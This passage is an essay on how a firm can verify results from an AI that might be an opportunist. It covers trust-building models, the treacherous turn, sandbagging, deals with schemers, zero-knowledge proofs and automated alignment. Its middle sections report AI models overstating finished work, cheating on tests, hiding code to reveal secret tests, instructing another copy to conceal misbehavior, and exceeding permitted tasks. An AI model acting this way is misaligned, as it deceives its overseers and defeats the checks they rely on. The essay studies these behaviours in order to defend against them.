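People often start with small transactions when dealing with strangers and increase them if all goes well. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) summarizes two papers by the economist Joel Watson, from 1999 and 2002, that support this practice under certain conditions. In Watson's model, two partners don't know each other's type. One type prefers to cooperate as long as the other partner does. The other type prefers to betray, which benefits the betrayer, injures the partner and ends the relationship. Watson showed that starting with small stakes can allow two cooperative partners to cooperate forever. James Andreoni and others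 later found in experiments that people choose to start small when they can set the stakes themselves.

When an opportunist cheats depends heavily on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose cheating on a task pays 20 times as much as doing it honestly, and the discount is again 0.9. If the stakes grow by 5% from one task to the next, each task is worth 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as much as the one before. Honest work on all of them is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.945), or about 18 times as much as honest work on the first. Cheating on the first is worth 20 times as much, so the opportunist cheats immediately, when the firm has least to lose.

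If the stakes grow by 10% with each task, each later task is worth 0.99 of the one before, and honest work forever is worth 100 times the first task. The opportunist therefore works honestly until the stakes stop growing. Honest work is then worth only 10 times the current task, so the opportunist cheats when the stakes are highest. A firm that raises the stakes quickly thus gives an opportunist a reason to behave well until the factory, while raising them slowly may expose it early.

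Atakan and his co-authors' own model is closer to the case of a firm that hands decisions over to an AI. In each round, an adviser gives information to a decision-maker who may secretly have different goals. The decision-maker can either act as the adviser would like or pursue its own interest. The adviser controls how much is at stake in each round, and does best by starting small if the possible conflict of interest is large, but does better by starting with the most important decisions if the possible conflict is small.

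One of Atakan and colleagues' examples has ten rounds and a 90% chance that the decision-maker is biased. The stakes quadruple each round, so the first six rounds together carry less than 0.4% of the total. In these rounds a biased decision-maker always does what the adviser wants, so the chance that the decision-maker is biased stays at 90%. After that, a biased decision-maker sometimes pursues its own interest instead. By the final round, which carries 75% of the total stakes, a decision-maker with a clean record still has a 50% chance of being biased, and a biased one always pursues its own interest.

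Both sides do better this way than if the biased decision-maker had revealed itself at the start, because the adviser gets good decisions for most of the relationship. A firm could similarly get a lot of useful work from an opportunistic AI by starting with small tasks. But those tasks lead the AI to behave well without making it more trustworthy, and a firm that saves its largest decision for last relies on the AI when the AI has the least reason to behave well.

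### True reports from double agents

During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 turned German spies in Britain into double agents. The agents sent Germany many true reports, which British officials chose because they would do little damage. The best known agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, the British let him warn his German controllers of the invasion of France, too late to be useful. Three days later he reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. Other agents' reports and a fictitious army in south-east England supported the same story, so nobody can say how much Garbo achieved by himself.

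Germany's intelligence officers could confirm that Garbo's warning was true, but they would have done better to ask what the British lost by sending it. A true report is weak evidence of loyalty if the sender loses nothing by sending it. For the same reason, a firm learns more about an AI's honesty when the AI volunteers that its own promising design has failed than when it delivers its twenty-first small improvement.

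Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treats double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as the same kind of resource. Using one to surprise an opponent risks revealing it, so its owner must choose between using it now and saving it for a more important occasion. The opportunist faces the same choice between the deception worth 5 and the one worth 50.

Waiting also carries risks for the AI. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a mathematical model of double agents who serve two rival agencies, implies that such arrangements must eventually collapse. Each agency keeps updating its beliefs about the agent, the risks add up, and cooperation breaks down as the end approaches. An agent with a 5% chance of exposure each month has only a 36% chance of avoiding it for twenty months. A firm can raise that monthly risk by testing an AI often and unpredictably. It can't rely on time alone, because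 a deception may only need to last until a certain date, as Garbo's did until the summer of 1944.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI and called the result the "treacherous turn". He imagined an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who control it. While it is weak, it cooperates, because people would shut it down or modify it if it didn't. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its own goals, and anyone who judged it by its past behavior would get no warning.

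Bostrom's treacherous turn is a more extreme scenario than Sobel's, because the AI waits until it has enough power to overpower humanity, while Sobel's enemy waits only until a lie is valuable enough. People who doubt that an AI could ever become that powerful may reject Bostrom's scenario. But the battery firm would still be in danger if, on one large task, the AI stood to gain more from faking or withholding the result than from keeping the firm's trust.

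Bostrom's scenario adds a problem that the economic models lack, because AI systems become more capable while a chain store stays the same from round to round. An AI may have been honest about a cell design last year only because it lacked the skill to fake one, and it may have that skill now.

### Faking and withholding

A fake gives the firm something to examine. Even if every test misses the defect, the cells will eventually fail in customers' cars. The firm will have lost a lot of money, but it will know something was wrong.

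Withholding leaves no such defect to find, because an AI that could design a better cell and doesn't looks the same from outside as one that can't. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy with the same advantage. The target knows it has an adversary but not whether the adversary has a secret source of information. To appear ignorant, the spy waits a while before using its information, and the target then starts to act more openly. An AI that seems less capable than it is could benefit in a similar way, because people usually supervise a weak system less closely.

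Withholding can therefore suit a cautious opportunist better than faking. Suppose faking a result would bring it 50, but the firm would catch the fake nine times out of ten. Faking is then worth 5 on average, and the opportunist would give up later work worth 9. Withholding the result might bring it only 2, perhaps because the firm keeps paying for the search, but if the firm can't detect this, the opportunist also keeps the later work. In experiments, some AI models have deliberately done worse on tests when they had a reason to.

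The AI's working notes might show whether it failed to find a larger result or found one and withheld it. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A model that found a better cell and didn't report it may have mentioned the cell there. But if a company trains its model to produce chains of thought that look innocent, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing what it does.

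An AI may also withhold a result for an innocent reason. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyzed an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but worries about seeming biased. If the truth matches what a biased adviser would say, the honest adviser has a reason to lie. An adviser who cares enough about their reputation conveys no information at all. Suppose an AI discovers that the firm would get much better batteries by giving AI systems more control over its laboratory. An honest AI might keep quiet because the recommendation would look self-serving. If the firm punishes every suspicious-looking suggestion instead of checking it, the firm may miss some true ones.

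### Overclaiming and cheating in current systems

AI systems already overstate what they have done, especially when their work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's extensive experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These models often stopped partway through large tasks and reported that they had finished. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several jobs without waiting for each to end. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, left the program using the old ones, and did none of the testing he had requested. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility.

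In another case, several copies of an AI tried different ways to improve a score, and one of them cheated blatantly. The model that merged their work didn't clearly point out the cheating when it described the approaches, so the researcher wasted time refining a combination that included the cheat. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

The same models usually told the truth when he asked a direct question. When he asked whether the program had been converted, the model said it hadn't. The model that merged the approaches identified the cheating as soon as he asked about it. A firm should therefore ask an AI specifically what it left out, which parts it didn't test and whether any result came from a shortcut. The answers aren't guaranteed to be honest, but asking takes little effort. Having a second AI review the work was of limited help, because misleading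 write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewer even when it had been told to look for that exact type of cheating.

This is one person's account, and he deliberately uses AI on tasks that are difficult and hard to check. Anthropic has since replaced both models. He expected much of this behavior to improve within a year, but thought something similar would very probably persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work.

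Tests by outside organizations support this. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run on its standard test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges both cheating and fabrication in its documentation for the model. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

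METR nevertheless found this somewhat reassuring. The misbehavior was fairly obvious, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The last row of the first table describes this problem, in which a spotless record makes it more likely that the model is an opportunist. METR noted that it could not settle the matter by testing a model before release, because settling it would require deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, although METR states that their review didn't change its conclusions.

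In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news reports don't give how often either model deceived its testers, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

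These cases show that an AI can work honestly on tasks people can easily check and mislead them on tasks they can't. None of them shows an AI building trust in order to exploit it later. The AI systems cheated on tests and ordinary jobs, where they had little to gain and people caught them. An AI waiting for a bigger opportunity would have avoided that. But a firm that tests an AI on small, easily checked tasks and then relies on it for a large one that is hard to check could end up with much the same result as if the AI had planned it.

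### Whether AI systems could wait

A patient opportunist needs stable goals that extend over many tasks, and current AI systems may not have such goals. Redwood Research's post attributes the overselling to a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a coherent hidden goal. If that is right, the calculation with the discount of 0.9 doesn't describe these systems, because they aren't weighing later gains.

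However, their goals could become longer-term. Companies want AI systems that can complete projects lasting weeks or months, and one way to train them is to reward results that arrive much later. The post warns that this could also teach a system to care about whether people ever discover its shortcuts. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model such as Opus 4.6 was waiting for a better opportunity, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system trained on year-long projects is doing so.

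A related objection is that AI systems don't carry memories from one job to the next, whereas Garbo knew what he had told the Germans and why. The copy of a model that delivers a small result typically stops running when the task ends. A different copy receives the large task and may have no record of the trust the first one earned.

Copies of the same model can follow the same policy without communicating or sharing memory. If a model tends to be honest when a check seems likely and to cheat when a large gain seems safe, every copy will have that tendency. Training can produce it by rewarding honest work on tasks that graders can check and impressive-looking work on tasks that they can't. Each copy only has to recognize which situation it is in, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning at length about its test environment. The lack of shared memory does make it harder to carry out a plan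 in which one copy accepts a loss so that another can benefit. The copies would need to share a goal, not just a tendency. Redwood Research considers the absence of hidden shared memory one of the main reasons such plans are unlikely at present, but thinks AI companies may well introduce such memory.

The simplest objection is that ordinary training flaws explain all the behavior observed so far. If graders reward work that looks complete, a model will learn to make its work look complete. OpenAI is treating GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior as a training problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the underlying model, look for the root cause, and use further training to reward correct behavior.

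A training flaw is probably the best explanation of the evidence so far. It fits how clumsy the cheating is and how readily the models admit it. A model with such a flaw should oversell any work that is hard to check, even when almost nothing is at stake, whereas a patient opportunist should be careful with trivial work and cheat only when the gain is large. Researchers could test the two explanations by varying the apparent stakes while keeping the task and the apparent chance of detection the same. So far, the overselling of routine programming jobs looks much more like a training flaw.

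A model that passed this comparison might be honest, or it might have recognized the experiment. Redwood Research illustrates this difficulty with two imaginary places. In "Easyland", AI systems have no hidden plans. In "Lurkville", they have such plans but are waiting, and the two places look the same until someone catches them. People can be confident they are in Easyland if they have good evidence that AI systems can't yet keep such a plan secret. That evidence gets weaker as the systems improve, and retraining a model until its visible deception disappears is not a substitute for it.

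The battery firm's best precautions depend on why the AI might fake a result. If the cause is a training flaw, the firm can learn a lot from small tasks, provided they are as hard to check as the large one and the firm checks them thoroughly anyway. If the AI is waiting for a bigger opportunity to cheat, it will do even those tasks honestly, and the firm has to get its evidence from the large result itself.

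## Checking that a result exists before it is handed over

An AI may refuse to show its large result until it gets something in return, such as money or more computing power. The battery firm then faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. It can't tell what a secret design is worth without seeing it, but once it has seen the design, it no longer needs to pay. Burstein's *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* gives patents and copyright as the usual solution, because they let a seller show an idea and still stop others from using it. They help less here because an AI can't hold a patent, nobody can patent a theorem, and a patent doesn't guarantee that a battery will last ten years.

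In *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, Leppälä (2013) argues that buyers can know in advance how relevant a piece of information is to them, but are unsure whether the seller was able to obtain it and will report it reliably. The battery firm knows that a cell storing 400 watt-hours per kilogram could earn it hundreds of millions of dollars, but not whether the AI has a design for one or is bluffing.

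### Anagrams and fingerprints

Seventeenth-century scientists sometimes announced a discovery as a scrambled sentence so that they could claim it without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force", meaning that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Readers were unlikely to work out the law from the letters, but they could easily check that Hooke's sentence matched them.

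Galileo's anagram of 1610 was less successful. He scrambled a 37-letter Latin sentence announcing that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. The astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different sentence, which he took to mean that Mars had two moons. Because the letters fit both sentences, Galileo could have waited to see which discovery held up and then claimed that one. His original sentence was wrong because his telescope was too weak to show that Saturn has rings. The anagram recorded his belief but could not show whether it was true.

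A cryptographic commitment replaces the anagram with a digital fingerprint, like those the firm could request for the 1,000 simulations. The AI adds a long random number to its design file, publishes the fingerprint of the two together, and later reveals both. It can't change its claim afterward, as Galileo could have, because nobody can in practice find a second file with the same fingerprint. Nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the file either. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the AI committed to the name of one of 100 known electrolytes, the firm could compute all 100 fingerprints and see which one matched.

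A commitment proves that the file existed when the AI published the fingerprint and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the design works, or even that the file contains a design. An AI could also publish 1,024 commitments, one for every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and open only the one that turned out to be right. The firm should ask for a complete list of the AI's commitments and a date for opening each one, and again count any that stay closed as failures.

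Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published fingerprints of documents describing some of the flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Until then, readers could not tell whether a fingerprint came from a description of a real flaw or from nonsense, but the deadline meant that a bluff would eventually be exposed.

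### Proving possession of a secret

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that a claim is true, so it can expose a bluff without disclosing the secret. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson designed one for the puzzle of coloring points joined by lines, using three colors, so that no line joins two points of the same color.

Suppose an AI claims to have solved such a puzzle with 1,000 lines. The AI and the verifier go through these steps:

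1. The AI swaps the three colors at random throughout its solution. For example, red points might become blue, blue points green and green points red.
2. It makes a separate commitment to the color of each point.
3. The verifier picks one line at random.
4. The AI opens the commitments for the two points at the ends of that line.
5. The verifier checks that the opened colors match the commitments and differ from each other.

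The AI and the verifier repeat this many times, with a new swap of colors and new commitments each time. If the AI has no solution, any coloring it commits to has at least one line joining two points of the same color. The verifier has at least one chance in 1,000 of picking that line in each round, so an AI without a solution passes all *k* rounds with probability at most 0.999^*k*.

| Rounds | Highest chance that a bluffer survives |
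|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 20,000 | About 1 in 490 million |

The verifier learns nothing about the solution because each round shows only two different colors in random order, which the verifier could have produced by rolling a die. If the AI used the same colors every time, the verifier could gradually piece the solution together. As with the simulations, the AI has to commit to its coloring before the verifier chooses two points, or it could color just those two and ignore the rest of the puzzle.

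The coloring puzzle is important because a computer can translate any claim in NP into one. The translated puzzle has a solution exactly when the claim is true, and anyone who has the certificate can work out the coloring. One such claim is that a certain theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million lines. The puzzle for that claim would be enormous, so practical systems use more efficient mathematics. Many also replace the verifier's random choices with numbers computed from a fingerprint of the prover's commitments, so that anyone can check the proof later.

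### Hiding a Lean proof

The first system to do this for Lean was zkPi, which Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University presented in 2024. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, the US National Security Agency gave the zkPi paper an award for the year's best scientific paper on cybersecurity. Someone who has a Lean proof can use zkPi to convince others that the proof exists without showing it to them. For example, a company could prove that its software is safe without revealing how the software works. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *microLean and macroLean* that zkPi doesn't support some features of Lean, including the one that lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same.

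For a course project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wang and colleagues ran the proof checker nanoda inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs an ordinary program on secret data and produces a proof of what the program found. Their system, macroLean, accepts all of Lean but is very slow. Lean checks a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in 2.6 thousandths of a second, while macroLean took 16 minutes to produce a zero-knowledge version. A verifier could then check that version in about a quarter of a second.

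Most of those 16 minutes went on a final step that takes about as long for any proof. The other two minutes were about 46,000 times as long as the ordinary check. Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the export of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, so with the same slowdown that check would take more than two years of computing. This is a rough estimate from a trivial theorem, and many machines could share the work, but a slowdown on this scale would have made it hard for Alpöge to have his proof checked while keeping it secret.

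A hidden proof also makes it harder to discover a bug in the checker. A week-old copy of nanoda accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and people found the cause by taking the disproof apart. If its author had used that copy to produce a zero-knowledge proof, others would have known only that nanoda had accepted a disproof. A verifier who agrees to a hidden proof should therefore ask the AI to repeat it with a second checker, and to redo it whenever someone fixes a serious bug in either checker. The theorem isn't hidden, so people can still check that it matches the problem they meant.

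### Google's secret circuit

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a method that could help criminals. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A public key is easy to calculate from a private one, but ordinary computers can't reverse the calculation. A large enough quantum computer could, and Google had found a way to do it with far fewer computing resources. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that they wanted to warn people without showing attackers how to carry out the attack. They also feared that estimates without evidence could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies.

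The attack repeats a calculation called point addition 28 times. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, proved that they had a circuit for this step that needs at most 1,175 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. Each repetition needs about 0.2 million more gates to look up numbers in tables, so the whole attack needs about 28 × 2.9 million = 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced.

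To produce the proof, a zero-knowledge virtual machine ran a program that tested the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. The program calculated these inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't choose easy ones. However, a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit, getting new inputs each time, until it passed. The test therefore had to be very hard to pass by luck. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 10^39, so even trillions of attempts would almost certainly fail. Errors on fewer than 1% of inputs do little harm, because they make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

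Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a proof of an even better circuit less than three weeks later. The company found two kinds of bug in Google's testing program. One let a circuit use Toffoli gates without the program counting them. The other let a circuit reset a qubit to 0 in a single step, which a real quantum computer can't do this way because these operations have to be reversible. Google's original checking code accepted the forged proof that the circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although it used about 6 million of those gates.

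Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits accepts that the bugs don't affect Google's scientific claims. But the forgery shows that even a verifier who doesn't need to trust the prover must still trust the software. A bluffing AI could search for the same kinds of bug, and AI systems have already found several in Lean's kernel.

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) gave more direct evidence for Google's claim by publishing circuits, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. By September, participants in an open contest had beaten Google's published figures. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how Google's circuits compare, because it published only upper limits on their qubit and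 gate counts, as *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes.

Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, no longer thinks hiding the circuits was the right strategy. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he explains that Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the team's earlier papers. He also argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. In a world with powerful quantum computers, criminals would also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

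An AI that sells results would face the same difficulty. If it showed that a statement has a proof, the buyer could ask a different AI to find one, knowing that one exists. The first AI would lose some of its bargaining power even though it had kept its proof secret.

A zero-knowledge proof would help the battery firm less. It could show that a secret design stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram in an agreed computer simulation, but not that the simulation is accurate for real cells. The design might also exploit an error in the simulation, as Trail of Bits' circuit exploited errors in Google's program.

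### Confidential review, escrow and delayed payment

The firm can use older arrangements that let someone examine or test the design before the seller (the AI or the company that runs it) is paid. Each requires at least one side to trust somebody, and they differ in when they expose a bluff.

| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | When a bluff comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | Both sides trust the reviewers, the firm to judge well and the seller to keep the secret | When the reviewers ask for the design |
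| Escrow | Both sides trust whoever holds the design and the money | When someone opens the design and tests it |
| Release in stages | The firm trusts that later parts exist, and the seller trusts the firm to keep paying | When the AI can't supply the next part |
| Payment after verification | The seller trusts the firm, or a neutral laboratory, to report the result honestly | When the result fails the test, before the firm pays |

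Confidential review is the quickest way to catch an AI that claims a result it doesn't have. OpenAI used it for its Yang–Mills proof, and Anthropic used it for the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Professional security experts read 198 of Claude's reports on these flaws and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as Claude had. This is better evidence than a fingerprint because people outside Anthropic read the reports. However, Anthropic paid them and published the figures itself. Reviewers of a battery design could confirm that it is complete and plausible, but they would have to build the cell to know whether it lasts.

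In escrow, a neutral party holds both the design and the firm's money and releases them once an agreed condition is met. If the condition is only that the seller deposits a file, a seller who is bluffing can deposit a worthless one and collect the money. The condition should instead be that a neutral laboratory has built the cell and the cell has passed the agreed tests.

In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues propose replacing the neutral party with sealed computer hardware. Each side sends an AI agent into the sealed system, where the buyer's agent can inspect the invention without leaking it. If the agents agree on a price, the system releases the invention and the payment together, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains. Both sides have to trust the hardware and their own agents. Stephenson and colleagues expect the agents to make mistakes, but calculate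 that limits on spending and on which offers to accept would preserve most of the benefit. The method suits a Lean proof, which an agent can check inside the system, better than a battery, which it can't build there.

Releasing a design in stages limits how much the firm can lose at once, but the size of each payment matters. Suppose the firm pays $2 million for each of five parts, and a bluffer can assemble the first four from published research. The bluffer collects $8 million before the firm discovers that the fifth part doesn't exist. The firm would do better to ask for the hardest part first, or to hold back most of the money for it. The seller may object that once the firm has the hardest part, it can work out the others and stop paying. This is Arrow's paradox on a smaller scale, and the two sides may need escrow for that one part.

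Paying only after verification discourages bluffing, though not always enough. Suppose the firm will pay $100 million if the cell passes a test that 10% of false designs and 95% of true ones pass. A bluffer with a worthless design can still expect to make $10 million on average. If the seller also has to put down a deposit of $12 million, which it loses if the cell fails, bluffing costs it an average of

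0.9 × $12 million − 0.1 × $100 million = $0.8 million.

A seller with a true design still expects to make 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $12 million, or $94.4 million. The deposit would have to be larger if the seller could build a fake likely to pass the test.

The firm also has to be able to withhold what the AI asks for in return. An AI that asks for computing power "to finish the design" already has what it wanted by the time the firm discovers there is no design, and the firm can't take back computing time the AI has used.

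### Deals with AI systems

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against the people who control them. In his summary, *Linkpost* (Buck, 2025), Shlegeris suggests paying such systems to cooperate and to reveal that they are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their developers did not intend. A system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might accept because it has no better option.

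An AI might also confess falsely to get the payment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are schemers and half of them accept the offer, while 5% of the other 900 confess falsely. That would produce 50 true confessions and 45 false ones. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. For instance, the AI might point out a flaw it had hidden in a program. The developers could check that the flaw exists, but they would also need dated copies of the program to rule out that the AI had added it after hearing the offer.

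The comment also proposes treating an AI's acceptance of a deal as evidence that it was scheming, though it acknowledges many practical difficulties. A refusal would be much harder to interpret. It could come from an AI that has nothing to confess, one that expects to gain more by waiting, or one that doesn't believe it will receive what it was promised.

An AI has good reasons for that last doubt. It can't easily go to court if people break their promise, and it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test because its developers control what it sees. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* builds on the Redwood proposal and Lukas Finnveden's work on cooperating with misaligned AI systems, but recommends favoring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over trying to make people's long-term promises more believable. For example, an AI could trade a formal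 proof for an agreed amount of computing time. Trading a research plan for resources in 2040 wouldn't qualify, because neither side could verify what the other was offering.

Paying for withheld results also gives AI systems a reason to withhold them. If a firm pays extra whenever an AI says it has withheld a result, an AI that would have delivered its best battery design in its ordinary work may learn to save it for a deal. The firm could reduce this incentive by paying the same for a result whether the AI delivers it at once or reveals it later.

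## Safety methods proposed by an AI

Suppose an AI company asks its best model how to make the next, more capable model safe. The model proposes a training method that it says will stop its successor from deceiving people or resisting their control. The company must decide whether to train the successor this way and deploy it.

Verifying safety methods proposed by an AI is a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading proposal for aligning AI far more capable than people, in which AI agents do more and more of the research as they improve. Whether people can do this safely is "basically the key question for solving alignment", according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025).

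### Why the usual checks fall short

A formal proof that the method works would be ideal, but somebody would have to write the theorem, and there is no agreed formal definition of "will not work against people". Any theorem about a model's behavior in the world would also need assumptions, which can be as unrealistic as the constant speeds in the drone software's proof. The AI could supply the theorem along with the proof, but then the company would depend on the AI to explain what the theorem means, and a proof checker can't confirm that explanation.

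Experiments have a different weakness. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that developers have to train and test a safety method on systems too weak to do serious damage, and that some problems may not appear in such systems. If a model has no way to escape human control, researchers can't observe what it would do with one. They can fake an escape route and train the model not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects this fix to fail once a much more capable system thinks in different ways.

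The first real use may also be irreversible. The battery firm could run a pilot line and test its cells for thousands of cycles before building a factory. But if a safety method fails on a system that can take control away from people, they may get no chance to retrain it and try again. By the earlier arithmetic, a company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, and it can't run any under the conditions that matter without taking the risk.

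The AI may also have a stake in which method is chosen. It could recommend one that secretly gives its successor the AI's own goals, and a long record of honest small results would not rule this out. The plan that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* examines therefore begins by confirming that the research agents are not scheming. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong.

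### Whether people can recognize a good method

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people would only have to build an AI that could do useful alignment research and then evaluate its work, instead of solving the whole problem themselves. He considers evaluating research much easier than producing it. For example, comparing smartphones is easier than designing a better one, and employers can judge an employee's work in far less time than it takes to do it.

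Leike's evidence from academic research comes from the AI conference NeurIPS, which had separate committees judge the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. The committees could also agree on a wrong decision because both overlooked the same mistake.

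Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes a similar view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they become catastrophically dangerous. He doubts that they would hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because training favors systems that do impressive-looking work. This argument is a reason to expect an AI to propose impressive-looking safety methods, but it doesn't show that the methods will be sound.

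Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with ordinary research fails when an AI knows things that people don't. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physical laws nobody had discovered yet. He argues that any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would depend on knowledge of this kind, so people could not check it by working out its consequences. If they could, he argues, they would not have needed the AI to make it.

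In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI to have flaws that its buyers miss, even if the AI is neither hostile nor especially clever, because the buyers don't understand what they need or what to look for. He sees the same problem in household goods. He believes that most of the things in his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, have flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the things, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He still thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI, but he wouldn't expect it to succeed.

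A refrigerator with hidden flaws still keeps food cold, so someone who can't design one is better off buying it. A company can also refuse any safety method it doesn't understand and ask for a clearer one. But a comment on Wentworth's essay points out that refusing unclear methods only helps when reviewers know they are unsure. The dangerous proposals are the ones reviewers feel sure about because they have overlooked something.

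Both sides could be right about whether checking is easier than inventing. Suppose a method has ten serious flaws and reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each one. Their work may be far easier than the inventor's, but if their misses are independent, they have only a 35% chance of finding all ten. Most engineering can tolerate missed flaws because they show up in use and people fix them. Christiano accepts that this may not happen for alignment, since companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it. That weakens his appeal to experience in other fields, where failures eventually expose mistakes.

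Leike acknowledges that work may be much harder to evaluate when somebody has designed it to fool the evaluator. For example, a malicious AI could write training code that plants a hidden fault in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Running the code to test it might be unsafe, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Leike's general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it may therefore fail when the company most needs it.

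The two sides also disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Yudkowsky guesses that roughly half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will first appear after AI systems have started to disguise their behavior. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks earlier experiments can still teach them something. He argues that researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker systems and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems. His argument depends on whether solutions found in weaker systems would still work in stronger ones.

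### What experiments can settle

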